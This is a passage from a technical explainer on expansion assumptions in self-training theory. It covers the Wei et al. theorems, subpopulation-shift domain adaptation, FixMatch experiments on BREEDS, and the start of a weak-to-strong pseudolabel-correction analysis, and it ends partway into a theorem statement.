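
The overlap matters because it passes agreement from one input to another. Suppose z lies in both B(x) and B(x′). If a classifier gives x the same label as all its transformed versions, and does the same for x′, then x and x′ both share z's label. They therefore agree with each other, although training never compared them directly. The intermediate z doesn't have to be a natural input, so it could be a blurred crop unlike any real photograph.

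A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the paper draws this as a two-column graph like the one for co-training, with natural images on one side and augmented versions on the other. Two images are neighbours if they connect to the same augmented version.

Let P_i be the distribution of inputs in class i. The class satisfies *(a, c)-expansion* if, for every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a,

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{ c · P_i(V), 1 }.

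The number a is the largest size that counts as "small", and the minimum with 1 caps the requirement at the whole class. The data satisfy (a, c)-expansion if every class does.

This definition counts a neighbour in full even if the two inputs share only one very unlikely transformed version. The 2004 definition, by contrast, weighted each connection by its probability. Wei and colleagues can ignore the weights because they measure consistency in an equally strict way. Their *consistency loss* is

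R(G) = the probability that some x′ in B(x) has G(x′) ≠ G(x).

A single disagreement anywhere in B(x) makes G inconsistent at x, however rarely augmentation would produce that version.

Separation bounds the same loss for the ground truth G*: R(G*) ≤ μ. Wei and colleagues expect μ to be very small for high-dimensional data.

### An objective that uses no labels

Suppose there are K classes and we know K, but have no labels. Minimising the consistency loss alone would achieve nothing, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly consistent. Wei and colleagues exclude it with a constraint. They

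minimise R(G), subject to P(G(x) = y) > max{ 2/(c − 1), 2 } · R(G) for each of the K labels y.

The constant classifier is never inconsistent, but it fails this test because it also never uses some of the labels, and zero is not greater than zero. If c = 1.5, a classifier passes only if it uses each label more than four times as often as it is inconsistent.

**Theorem (learning without labels).** Suppose the data satisfy (1/2, c)-expansion for some c > 1 and separation with R(G*) ≤ μ. Suppose also that the smallest class has probability greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ. Then every classifier that minimises the objective has error at most

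max{ c/(c − 1), 2 } · μ,

once we rename its labels in the best possible way.

The renaming is unavoidable, as it was for Dasgupta and colleagues, because swapping two labels everywhere changes neither the consistency loss nor the set of label frequencies. The theorem therefore measures error under the one-to-one matching of labels to classes that gives the fewest mistakes.

| Expansion factor c | Each label must be used more often than | Error is at most |
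|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20 · R(G) | 11μ |
| 1.5 | 4 · R(G) | 3μ |
| 2 or more | 2 · R(G) | 2μ |

The guarantee weakens quickly as c approaches 1. It stops improving at c = 2, because a set that contains half a class can at most double. Any c above 1 is enough here. The companion theorem on learning from a teacher's labels requires c above 3, but only for sets no larger than the set of examples the teacher mislabels.

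Wei and colleagues suggest that their theory helps explain why representation-learning methods such as SimCLR and BYOL work. These methods train a network to produce similar outputs for augmented versions of the same image. Stronger augmentation improves SimCLR's representations, and in the theory it raises c. The connection is an analogy, since these methods output vectors and do not solve the constrained problem above. The table suggests that extra expansion has limited value in this theorem, while stronger augmentation can keep increasing μ.

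### Why a consistent classifier cannot split a class

Suppose a perfectly consistent classifier gives some dogs label 1 and the rest label 2. One of the two groups holds at most half of the class. Because c is greater than 1, that group's neighbourhood is larger than the group, so some dog in the group has a neighbour in the other group. The two dogs share a transformed version z, and consistency would require z to have both labels, which is impossible. So the classifier must give every dog the same label.

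Real classifiers are inconsistent on some share R(G) of inputs, and the full proof has to count what this allows.

1. **The boundary is inconsistent.** Pick a class and one or more labels. Let U be the inputs of that class that have one of those labels and at which G is consistent. Now take a neighbour x of U that belongs to the same class but lies outside U. It shares some z with a member of U, and z has that member's label. If x has none of the chosen labels, it disagrees with z, so G is inconsistent at x. If x does have one of them, only inconsistency can have kept it out of U. The whole boundary of U therefore lies among the inconsistent inputs and has probability at most R(G).

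2. **Expansion makes the boundary large.** If U holds at most half of its class, the boundary has probability at least (c − 1) · P(U), or at least P(U) when c is 2 or more. Combined with the first step, this gives P(U) ≤ max{1/(c − 1), 1} · R(G). The same limit applies to a union of such sets from several classes, if the union holds at most half of each class.

3. **Each label claims one class.** The constraint makes every label common enough to exceed this limit, even after we remove the inconsistent inputs. So each label must cover more than half of the consistent inputs in at least one class. Two labels cannot both have a majority in the same class, and there are as many labels as classes, so the matching is one-to-one.

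4. **Few inputs are left over.** Consider the consistent inputs whose label is not the one matched to their class. They make up at most half of each class, so by the second step their total probability is at most max{1/(c − 1), 1} · R(G). Adding the inconsistent inputs gives a total error of at most max{c/(c − 1), 2} · R(G).

For example, if c = 1.5 and R(G) = 1%, at most 2% of inputs are consistently wrong and at most another 1% are inconsistent. These four steps apply to any classifier that satisfies the constraint. Only the final bound, R(G) ≤ μ, requires G to be the minimiser. The ground truth satisfies the constraint because its smallest class is large enough, so the minimiser is at least as consistent as the ground truth, which gives the bound.

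The argument fails if a class consists of two unconnected groups. Suppose half of all images are dogs and half are cats, and the dogs form two equal groups with no path between them. A classifier can give label 1 to one group of dogs and label 2 to all other images. This classifier is perfectly consistent and uses both labels often, yet it mislabels 25% of images under the best matching. The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges that the analysis works for fine-grained classes that each form one connected piece, and may not apply to a broad class made of several sparsely connected subclasses.

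Tiny gaps in a class do less damage. Strictly, (1/2, c)-expansion fails if any group of inputs with positive probability has no neighbours outside itself, and a real class of images probably contains a few such groups. Wei and colleagues prove their theorem from a weaker condition that ignores every set with probability below some threshold q. Larger sets that hold at most half of each class must still have a boundary at least as large as the smaller of the set itself and a second constant ξ. If R(G) is below ξ and every label has probability above twice the larger of q and R(G), the error is at most max{q, R(G)} + R(G). Isolated groups therefore add at most about their own share of the data to the error, as long as the remaining inputs are well connected.

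### The Gaussian example

Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every coordinate. A typical point then lies at a distance of about 1 from the centre of its class. Wei and colleagues use no augmentation and let B(x) be a ball of radius 1/(2√d), so two inputs are neighbours if they lie within 1/√d of each other, which is one standard deviation of a single coordinate.

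To find the expansion factor, we need to know which sets grow the least when we add every point within one standard deviation of them. In the plane, the ordinary isoperimetric inequality implies that discs grow the least among shapes of equal area. For a Gaussian, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, half-spaces grow the least among sets of equal probability. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut.

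Half-spaces reduce the problem to one dimension. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A half-space of probability p ends at Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre, and its neighbourhood extends one standard deviation further. The neighbourhood therefore has probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1).

| Probability of the half-space | Probability of its neighbourhood | Growth factor |
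|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 9.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.68 |

The growth factor falls as p rises, so its smallest value for p up to a = 1/2 is 1.68. This exceeds 1.5, so the class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion.

The table also shows how much a single constant c leaves out about small sets. *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics* (2023) keeps this information by replacing c with a non-increasing function of the set's probability. The paper presents its version as equivalent to (a, c)-expansion, and *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses the same form.

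Separation requires the distance between any two class centres to be at least a constant times √(log d)/√d. In 10,000 dimensions, one standard deviation is 0.01, so if two equally common classes have centres 0.1 apart, the midpoint is five standard deviations from each. Gaussians always overlap slightly, so the ground truth here is the more likely class at each point. The ground truth is inconsistent only within half a standard deviation of the plane midway between the centres, where about 3.4 inputs in a million fall. With c = 1.5, the theorem bounds the error at about one in 100,000.

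Clustering these points by distance would fail, because two points from the same class are typically 1.414 apart and two points from different classes 1.418 apart, while individual distances vary by about 0.01. The example shows that expansion is a weaker condition than tight clustering. The separation it requires between class centres is also close to the minimum for any method. Wei and colleagues note that recovering the classes requires centres at least on the order of 1/√d apart, and their requirement is larger only by a factor of √(log d).

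The same reasoning covers other log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm), which satisfy similar isoperimetric inequalities. Earlier analyses of self-training mostly studied linear models on Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data.

### Curved classes

Images of dogs do not form a Gaussian cloud in pixel space. In a second example from Wei and colleagues, a *generator* produces each class. It maps a Gaussian point z in d dimensions, again with variance 1/d per coordinate, to an input Q(z) in a higher-dimensional space. We can think of z as a list of hidden factors, such as pose and lighting, and Q(z) as the resulting image. The class then occupies a curved d-dimensional surface, or *manifold*.

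They assume that the generator neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a factor κ:

(1/κ) · ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖Q(z) − Q(z′)‖ ≤ κ · ‖z − z′‖.

If B(x) is a ball of radius κ/(2√d), the class again satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. Two hidden points within 1/√d of each other produce inputs within κ/√d, so those inputs are neighbours. The neighbourhood of any set of inputs therefore includes everything generated from the neighbourhood of the corresponding hidden points, so it expands at least as much as in the Gaussian example.

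This proof uses only the upper limit on stretching. The lower limit ensures that the inputs have a typical size of at least about 1/κ, which is much larger than the radius as long as κ is well below the fourth root of d. With 10,000 hidden dimensions, that root is 10, so a generator with κ = 2 meets the condition. Its radius is 0.01, compared with a typical input size of at least about 0.5.

The example gives expansion for a much richer family of distributions, but it does not establish separation, because two classes with well-behaved generators could still lie on surfaces that touch or cross. The example also assumes that a single generator produces the entire class from one connected cloud, which excludes the divided dog class.

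### The population expands and the sample does not

In the Gaussian example, neighbours quickly disappear from a training sample as the dimension d grows. Two random points of the same class are neighbours with probability about 1 in 150,000 when d = 10 and about 1 in 5 trillion when d = 20, so the sample fails to expand even though the population does.

Earlier theories needed the connections to appear in the sample. They start from the *cluster assumption*, that inputs in the same cluster should share a label. *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) put this into probabilistic terms. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu) analyses a method that links two points if a chain of closely spaced unlabelled points runs between them and the estimated density varies smoothly along it. With m unlabelled points in d dimensions,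 the typical spacing between points is about m^(−1/d), and the method can detect a gap between two clusters only if the gap is wider than roughly this spacing. Ignoring logarithmic factors, detecting a gap half as wide takes 2^d times as many points, which is about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as many in 100.

Wei and colleagues avoid this problem because their method never has to find a chain. The consistency loss compares each training input only with its own transformed versions, so we can measure it one input at a time. The chains need to exist only in the population, provided that the classifier is also consistent on new inputs.

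But a classifier can have low inconsistency on the sample without learning anything about the classes. Since the transformation sets of the training inputs rarely overlap, it could assign each training input a random label and extend that label to the input's transformed versions. It would then be perfectly consistent on the sample and use every label often. In this theory, the model's limited complexity excludes such a classifier. A *parametric* model, such as a neural network with a given architecture, has a fixed set of weights that determine its labels on all inputs. If those weights are not too large and the network is consistent by a comfortable margin on many training inputs, standard generalization bounds imply that it is consistent on most new inputs too.

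The finite-sample theorem makes this precise with the *all-layer margin*, the smallest combined disturbance to the network's layers that would change its label. The robust version takes the smallest such margin over all transformed versions of an input. With high probability over the sample, the error is at most the sum of three terms:

- max{c/(c − 1), 2} times the share of training inputs whose robust margin is at most t, for a chosen threshold t > 0,
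- a complexity term proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to √q · (sum of the weight matrices' norms) / (t√n), where q is the width of the widest hidden layer and n is the number of unlabelled inputs,
- a smaller term that depends on the number of layers, the number of classes and 1/(c − 1), and that also shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n.

The theorem also has a sample version of the constraint, under which the network must predict each label with a sufficient margin on enough training inputs.

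At fixed weights and margins, halving the complexity term takes about four times as much data, whatever the dimension. The number of inputs required is polynomial in the dimension if some network of moderate size separates the true classes by a large enough margin, including on transformed inputs. Expansion does not guarantee that such a network exists, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training would find it.

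## Domain adaptation: expansion across source and target groups

In domain adaptation, labels are available for a *source* distribution S, but the student must classify inputs from a *target* distribution T, from which it sees only unlabelled inputs. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the classes stay the same but the kinds of input within each class change. In its example, the source photographs of dogs show poodles eating dog food and the target photographs show Labradors eating meat. The kinds may also stay the same while their proportions change. A "vehicle" class might be half cars and half motorcycles in the source, but 10% cars and 90% motorcycles in the target.

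A teacher trained on poodles may learn to recognise a curly coat and could then mislabel most Labradors. For a student trained on a teacher's labels, Wei and colleagues bound the error by 2/(c − 1) times the teacher's error on the target, plus 2c/(c − 1) times μ. Their theorem requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of every class, so it does not apply to a teacher that is wrong about most Labradors, even if it labels poodles perfectly. Cai and colleagues want a guarantee that depends on the teacher's labels only on the source, where the teacher has some information.

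### Matched groups and a consistent student

The source and target distributions each consist of m groups, with each source group S_i matched to a target group T_i. For example, S₁ might be the source's poodles and T₁ the target's Labradors, while S₂ and T₂ are two breeds of cat. All examples in S_i and T_i share the same true label y_i, and there can be many more groups than classes.

Expansion now has to hold within each joined group instead of each class. Unlike the theorem for learning without labels, this allows the dog class to consist of several unconnected breeds, as long as each part of the target connects to some part of the source. However, labels no longer spread through the whole class, so each group needs usable labels of its own.

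The teacher supplies these through a *margin* γ > 0. On every source group, the correct label must be more common among the teacher's labels than any wrong label k:

P(teacher says y_i on S_i) ≥ P(teacher says k on S_i) + γ.

The teacher can be wrong on all of T_i, because no condition applies there. With two classes and γ = 0.4, it can be wrong on 30% of each source group. With thirty classes and the same γ, it can be wrong on more than half of each source group, for instance if it labels 44% of the group correctly and gives no single wrong label to more than 4%.

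The student G then solves a constrained problem:

minimise P_S(G ≠ teacher), subject to R(G) ≤ μ.

The student's disagreement with the teacher is measured only on the source, but the consistency loss R is measured on a pool drawn half from the source and half from the target. The ground truth's inconsistency is also at most μ, so it meets the constraint, and Cai and colleagues assume that the hypothesis class contains it. Wei and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of disagreement and inconsistency, so a student can be more inconsistent if it agrees more closely with the teacher.

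The last constant, r, limits how much more common a group can be in the target than in the source: P_T(T_i) ≤ r · P_S(S_i). In the vehicle example, motorcycles go from 50% of the source to 90% of the target, so r = 1.8. A target group with no source counterpart would make r infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

### Multiplicative and constant expansion

Let P_i be the distribution of an input drawn from S_i half the time and from T_i otherwise, and let N(A) contain only neighbours from the same joined group. *(a, c)-multiplicative expansion* is the (a, c)-expansion of Wei and colleagues, applied to each P_i instead of each class. The theorem uses a = 1/2. Applying expansion to the joined group has a new consequence when the poodles and Labradors do not overlap, because the poodles then make up exactly half of their group. If c = 1.5, their neighbourhood must make up at least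 75% of the group, so at least half of the Labradors must be neighbours of some poodle. If c is 2 or more, essentially all of them must be.

Separation also requires that few dogs have cats as neighbours. The neighbourhoods therefore have to link one breed to another, and one domain to the other, without linking different classes. Neighbourhoods based on pixel distance are unlikely to do this. Cai and colleagues point out that one can measure distance between learned features instead, and their experiments rely on this.

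*(q, ξ)-constant expansion* is the weaker condition that Wei and colleagues used for classes with tiny gaps, again applied to groups. Let P be the pooled distribution. Every set A with P(A) ≥ q that holds at most half of each group must satisfy

P(N(A)) ≥ P(A) + min{ ξ, P(A) }.

Under constant expansion, sets larger than ξ only have to grow by the fixed amount ξ. This makes the condition easier to satisfy when large regions connect only through a narrow passage. The condition also allows small isolated clumps. In the dog example, a few Labradors that resemble poodles can be enough if the remaining Labradors connect to them through other Labradors.

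Suppose, for example, that μ = 0.001 and that a set with 20% of the pooled data gains only another 0.2% of the pooled data from its neighbours. Then c is at most 1.01, so the factor (c + 1)/(c − 1) in the multiplicative bound is at least 201. The same set passes the constant test with ξ = μ, since it gains twice the required amount. If all other sets above q = 0.001 also pass, the corresponding factor is 3.

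The definitions give S_i and T_i equal weight within a group, whereas the proof weights them by their shares of the pool. The two weightings are the same when a group is equally common in both domains.

### The bound on target error

**Theorem (subpopulation shift).** Under these assumptions and (1/2, c)-multiplicative expansion, the student's target error is at most

max{ (c + 1)/(c − 1), 3 } · 8rμ/γ.

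If c = 3, r = 2, γ = 0.4 and μ = 0.001, the first factor is max{2, 3} = 3 and the second is 0.04, so the bound is 0.12. The student then mislabels at most 12% of the target, even if the teacher mislabels all of it. The bound rises to 20% if c is lowered to 1.5, but stays at 12% for any c above 2.

The teacher's error rate does not appear in the bound, so for a fixed margin the bound shrinks to zero with μ, however many mistakes the teacher makes. This is possible because consistency is a hard constraint and because expansion holds for all sets up to half a group, not only for sets up to the size of the teacher's mistakes. Wei and colleagues had already remarked that, if expansion were strengthened in this way, students with low inconsistency would have guarantees like those for learning without labels.

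The proof can go as follows.

1. **Few inputs depart from their group's majority label.** In each group, find the label that G gives most often to inputs where it is consistent. Let M contain every input, consistent or not, to which G gives a different label from its group's majority. Among the consistent inputs in M, sort the minority labels of each group into two parts that each cover at most half of the group. As in the theorem without labels, the boundary of either part consists of inconsistent inputs, so each part has probability at most max{1/(c − 1), 1} · μ. Adding both parts and the inconsistent inputs gives P(M) ≤ C, where C = max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · μ.

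2. **A wrong majority label costs fit on the source.** Suppose the teacher's error on S_i is e_i. A student that gave all of S_i the correct label would disagree with the teacher on a share e_i of it. With a wrong label throughout, the share would be at least e_i + γ, because of the margin. The actual student can save at most the share of S_i that lies in M. Its total disagreement cannot exceed that of the ground truth, which is exactly e_i on every group. So γ times the source probability of all groups with a wrong majority label is at most P_S(M).

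3. **The target inherits the majority labels.** Groups with a wrong majority label are at most r times as common in the target as in the source. In all other groups, the student errs only on M. The target error is therefore at most (r/γ) · P_S(M) + P_T(M). Since r/γ is at least 1 and P_S(M) + P_T(M) = 2P(M), this is at most 2rC/γ.

This count is more direct than the published proof and lowers the theorem's constant from 8 to 2, so the example's bound falls from 12% to 3%. Cai and colleagues first separate out the groups where the student's disagreement with the teacher exceeds e_i by more than γ/2. They then bound the target error on these groups and on the rest separately, and each part contributes 4rC/γ to the bound.

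The first step needs two parts because, with three or more labels, the minority labels can together cover more than half of a group, for example, when the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. With two classes, one part is enough, and the factor becomes max{c/(c − 1), 2}, as in the theorem without labels.

The same steps show that the student corrects pseudolabels on the source. In the example, P_S(M) is at most 0.6% and groups with a wrong majority label hold at most 1.5% of the source, so the student errs on at most 2.1% of source inputs, compared with up to 30% for a two-class teacher. Some small groups may still be entirely mislabelled, because the theorem sets no minimum group size and limits only the total probability of such failures.

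Practitioners have to choose the limit on inconsistency without knowing μ, and too strict a limit can exclude the ground truth. For finite samples, Cai and colleagues add margin and complexity terms like those in the earlier theory.

### Correcting the constant-expansion bound

Constant expansion changes only the first step of the proof. With ξ = μ, each of the two parts has probability at most max{q, μ}, so C becomes 2 max{q, μ} + μ. The resulting bound on the target error is

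(2 max{q, μ} + μ) · 8r/γ.

The July 2021 version of the paper has 8rμ/γ in this theorem instead of 8r/γ. The extra μ appears to be a mistake. Multiplicative expansion implies constant expansion with q = μ/(c − 1) and ξ = μ, and substituting this q turns the bracket into max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · μ. The formula above then gives exactly the bound in the multiplicative theorem, while the July 2021 formula gives a bound smaller by another factor of μ. In the worked example, the extra μ would reduce the bound from 12% to 0.012% without any additional assumption.

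Other parts of the same work support the correction. The paper's lemma bounds the target error by 8r/γ times the bound on P(M), and its finite-sample theorem has no extra μ. The conference slides by Cai and colleagues also give 8r/γ times P(M). However, the generalised theorem for a third dataset is printed with the same extra factor.

### Connecting the domains through a third dataset

Sometimes no poodle in the source is close to any Labrador in the target. A large unlabelled collection of dog photographs may still connect them, for instance if it includes crosses between the two breeds. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem to such a collection, U, whose groups U_i contain both S_i and T_i. Expansion and consistency now have to hold on U, and the teacher still labels only the source. Under multiplicative expansion, the bound becomes

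max{ (c + 1)/(c − 1), 3 } · 4κrμ/γ,

where κ measures how well U covers the other two distributions. No set of inputs may be more than κ times as likely under S or T as under U. If U is the equal mixture of source and target, κ is 2 and the original theorem returns.

The paper states this coverage condition only within each group, but the proof compares the whole distributions, so each group must also be common enough in U. Otherwise, a student could be inconsistent on an entire group that is rare in U, copy the teacher's mistakes there, and still meet the constraint.

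A large collection can make κ large. If source and target each make up 1% of U, κ may be 100. With the other values from the worked example, the bound is then 6, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Recovering the 12% guarantee would require μ = 0.00002 on U.

The same theorem covers several other settings:

- If S, T and U are the same distribution, this is ordinary semi-supervised learning, with κ = r = 1.
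- If T equals U and S is only part of it, the labelled data cover a narrow portion of a large unlabelled dataset on which the student has to work.
- If U combines several source domains, the student may generalise to a target it never saw in training, as long as U covers that target. Not every source domain needs labels.

### FixMatch on BREEDS

Cai and colleagues ran their main experiment on Entity-30, a task from the *BREEDS* benchmarks (2020), which test whether image classifiers generalise to new subpopulations. Entity-30 has 30 broad classes of ImageNet photographs, such as insects and carnivores. Each broad class contains eight narrower ones, divided at random between source and target, so flies might appear only in the source and leafhoppers only in the target. The experiment used 157,487 labelled source images and 150,341 unlabelled target images.

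All models started from a ResNet-50 network pretrained with SwAV, a method that learns features from unlabelled images by assigning different augmentations of an image to the same cluster. The released network was pretrained on the ImageNet training set without labels, including the images in this task. Cai and colleagues finetuned it first on the labelled source images, then with FixMatch, which trains the network to give a strongly augmented image the label it predicts for a weakly augmented version.

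They compared this with DANN and MDD, two methods that try to make source and target features indistinguishable. This *distribution matching* can fail when class proportions differ between the source and target. If half the source vehicles but only 10% of the target vehicles are cars, matching the overall distributions may give some motorcycles features like those of cars. The table gives mean accuracies over three random seeds.

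| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the source only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

FixMatch scored almost 16 points higher than source-only training and 8.6 higher than MDD. About four of these points came from adding *distribution alignment*, which pushes the predicted class frequencies towards those of the labelled data. Without it, FixMatch reached 68.5%. Distribution alignment suits Entity-30 because the dataset's classes are approximately balanced in both domains. Cai and colleagues also tried three weights for FixMatch's consistency term but ran DANN and MDD with default settings.

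The source-only model mislabelled 43% of the target, so with roughly balanced classes it exceeded the earlier theorem's one-third limit for at least one class, and in this respect the experiment suits the new theory. But 57% accuracy on 30 classes is far above chance, so the experiment does not test a teacher that is useless on the target. It also does not measure expansion, μ or the margin on each group. FixMatch trains on its own target predictions as well, while the student in the theorem fits labels only on the source. Because the source labels were correct, the results cannot show whether the student corrects a faulty teacher on the source.

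Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, later separated the effects of pretraining and FixMatch on Entity-30. Target accuracy was 55.8% with neither, 66.4% with FixMatch alone, 66.0% with SwAV alone and 72.0% with both. FixMatch added 10.6 points without pretraining and 6.0 with it. The 2021 source-only baseline scored 56.7% despite starting from SwAV, so FixMatch's 16-point gain over that baseline may overstate what it contributes to a well-trained pretrained model. But the two experiments differ in pretraining data and training details, so comparing them directly cannot settle this.

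Cai and colleagues also tested two older benchmarks whose domains differ mainly in style. Office-31 has 4,652 images of objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Office-Home has 15,500 images, including artwork, clip art and photographs. They first trained with MDD, to bring the domains closer in feature space, and then finetuned with FixMatch. Average target accuracy rose from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31 and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home. These gains are small, and some of the improvement could come from the extra training, because there is no comparison that continues MDD training for the same time.

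FixMatch can also outperform distribution matching under shifts other than subpopulation shift. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), models trained on labelled photographs had to classify sketches of the same kinds of object. FixMatch reached 50.2% accuracy and DANN 39.4%. However, the experiment used labelled sketches for validation, which would not be available in a real adaptation problem.

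## Weak-to-strong learning: expansion between rightly and wrongly labelled inputs

The theorems for self-training and domain adaptation assume that the student is trained to be consistent, but practitioners of weak-to-strong learning rarely train for consistency. Lang and colleagues wanted a bound that applies however the student was trained, and that distinguishes cases where the student corrects its teacher from cases where it copies the teacher.

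### Why noise models do not fit

Many theories of learning from bad labels assume *class-conditional noise*, in which labels are flipped at random with a probability that depends only on the true class. Independent views produce this kind of noise in co-training. The two-word review rule's errors don't fit this assumption, because it is wrong on every negative review containing "incredible" and right on every negative review containing "horrible". Other theories let the probability of a flip vary from input to input, but for this rule it is always either 0 or 1.

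A related literature studies how to combine several crude rules into one pseudolabel. Its error bounds do not explain correction either. Lang and colleagues apply a bound from *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) to the two-word rule, assuming two equally common classes with the same error rate α and the same share of labelled reviews. On those reviews, the bound on the student's error is at least

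4α(1 − α).

This comes from comparing the probabilities implied by the rule's label with the true ones. If the rule labels a review positive, the review is positive with probability 1 − α and negative with probability α. When the label is right, the true probabilities are 1 and 0, so the total difference is 2α. When it is wrong, they are 0 and 1, so the total difference is 2(1 − α). The average over right and wrong labels is 4α(1 − α), which is 36% for a teacher that errs on 10% of reviews. This average exceeds α whenever α is below 3/4 and depends only on the teacher, so no choice of student can bring the bound below the teacher's own error.

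*Data Programming* (Ratner and colleagues, 2016) bounds the student's error, but it assumes that once we know the pseudolabel, the input contains no further information about the true label. Lang and colleagues point out that there would then be no reason to train a student.

### The same labels with two different students

The accuracies of the word-count and SentenceBERT students show how much correction depends on the hypothesis class. The two-word rule is right on 89.5% of the negative IMDb film reviews it labels and 67.1% of the positive ones. The word-count (or *bag-of-words*) student that Lang and colleagues trained had the same two accuracies, while the SentenceBERT student averaged 95.5% and 69.1% over five training runs. The SentenceBERT student's gain on positive reviews is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 4.6 points, so only its gain on negative reviews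 is clear.

When trained on true labels, a word-count classifier reached 84.9% accuracy on the whole test set, compared with 89.4% for SentenceBERT. Good word-count classifiers therefore exist, but training on the pseudolabels produced a copy of the teacher instead. Training details can matter too, since a penalty on large weights might keep a word-count classifier from copying the teacher.

A bound that depends only on the teacher and the data would give both students the same guarantee. In the abstract of their published paper, Lang and colleagues instead say that the student corrects the teacher's mistakes when it has difficulty fitting them without making further errors.

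### Expansion from one set to another

Within one class, the inputs that the teacher labels are divided into Good, which it labels correctly, and Bad, which it labels wrongly. Bad makes up a share α of these inputs, and Lang and colleagues assume that α is above 0 and below 1/2. The margin condition of Cai and colleagues is weaker when there are more than two classes.

Let A and B be any two sets of inputs. The data satisfy *(c, q)-expansion on (A, B)* if every subset U of B with P(U | B) > q has

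P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

In words, if a subset makes up a fraction p of B, and p is greater than q, then its neighbours must make up more than a fraction cp of A. The theorem on pseudolabel correction uses A = Bad and B = Good. If c = 0.8 and q is below 0.9, a set holding 90% of Good must have neighbours that cover more than 72% of Bad.

For example, suppose a negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden". The rule labels it positive, so it belongs to Bad. A paraphrase with "a horrible burden" gets the correct label, so it belongs to Good. The two reviews are neighbours, so a student that labels the paraphrase correctly and gives its neighbours the same label must also label the original correctly.

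The definition changes the one that Wei and colleagues put at the centre of their paper in three respects.

The older condition uses one set and counts all its neighbours in the same class, including mislabelled ones. The new condition uses two sets, one of inputs with correct pseudolabels and one of inputs with wrong pseudolabels, and counts only neighbours in the other set. Lang and colleagues compare it to the left-right expansion of Balcan and colleagues.

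**The expansion inequality has to hold only for subsets of Good that students in the hypothesis class generate.** Each student generates one subset, the inputs in Good on which it is right and consistent. Here, a student is consistent at an input if it gives all the input's neighbours the same label as the input itself, with no transformation sets in between. This restriction also makes it possible to estimate expansion from a finite sample. Balcan and colleagues relaxed expansion in a similar way in 2004 by defining it relative to a pair of hypothesis classes.

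This restriction matters a great deal when expansion runs from Good to Bad. Inputs in Good with no mislabelled neighbour do not expand into Bad, so if every subset had to expand, they could make up at most a share q of Good. The theorem below requires q to be under 60% when α is 10%. More than 40% of all correctly labelled inputs would then need a mislabelled neighbour, which is a demanding requirement when only one input in ten is mislabelled. With the restriction, the inputs without such a neighbour cause a problem only if some student is right and consistent on a large set of them and on no input that has a mislabelled neighbour.

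An exact copy of the teacher is such a student. It is right on all of Good and wrong on all of Bad, so it can be consistent only at correctly labelled inputs that have no mislabelled neighbour. If these inputs make up more than a fraction q of Good, a hypothesis class that contains the copy does not expand. If they make up less, expansion may hold, but the copy is inconsistent on so much of Good that the theorem does not apply to it. Either way, the theorem does not guarantee that a copy will correct any of the teacher's errors.

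**The size condition is reversed.** The older definition required every set *up to* size a to expand, while the new one requires this of sets *above* size q. One reason is that Wei and colleagues follow the mistakes a student repeats, which make up a small part of the class, while the new theorem concerns the student's correct answers on Good, which should make up most of it. The new definition can also require large sets to expand because it compares shares of two different sets, so all of Good can have neighbours covering all of Bad. The threshold q allows small groups of correctly labelled inputs to have no mislabelled neighbours.

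The two main definitions make the reversal look more abrupt than it is. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues prove their pseudolabel theorem from a weaker condition, which requires only that sets of mislabelled inputs above a certain size have enough neighbours outside the mislabelled region. This condition already includes a minimum set size and separates mislabelled inputs from the rest.

### Why c can be below 1

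Wei and colleagues' theorem on learning from a teacher's labels, which first appeared in 2020, requires c above 3, but c in the new theorem is at most 1 in the usual case, where the ground truth is one of the possible students and is consistent. The ground truth then generates the whole of Good, and the neighbours of Good cannot cover more than 100% of Bad. The proof of the simplified bound also uses c ≤ 1.

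The new definition uses a different scale from the older one, where c = 1 means no growth. Having no neighbours across the divide now gives c = 0, and c = 1 means that any large enough share of one set reaches at least an equal share of the other. A value below 1 therefore does not mean that sets shrink.

The two sets also differ in size, which affects how the old condition converts to the new units. Suppose the teacher mislabels 10% of a class, and c = 3 on the scale of Wei and colleagues. A set containing half of the mistakes is 5% of the class, so its neighbourhood must contain at least 15% of the class. Up to 10% could be mislabelled inputs, so the condition guarantees only that the neighbourhood includes correctly labelled inputs making up at least 5% of the class. That is 5.6% of Good, which contains 90% of the class. The original set is 50% of Bad, so the guaranteed expansion factor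 in the new units is 5.6% divided by 50%, or about 0.11.

This conversion describes expansion from Bad to Good, but the new theorem uses expansion from Good to Bad. No formula turns one into the other, because the two kinds of expansion apply to different families of sets.

The two theorems also use c differently. The 2020 bound multiplies the teacher's error by 2/(c − 1), which is below 1 only when c exceeds 3. In the new theorem, the neighbours of the student's correct answers are teacher mistakes that the student corrects, so any c above zero guarantees some correction, though not necessarily enough to outperform the teacher.

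### The theorem and its proof

Let D be the share of the class's labelled inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and ρ the share on which the student is inconsistent. As the May 2024 version of the paper states it, the theorem has three conditions besides 0 < α < 1/2:

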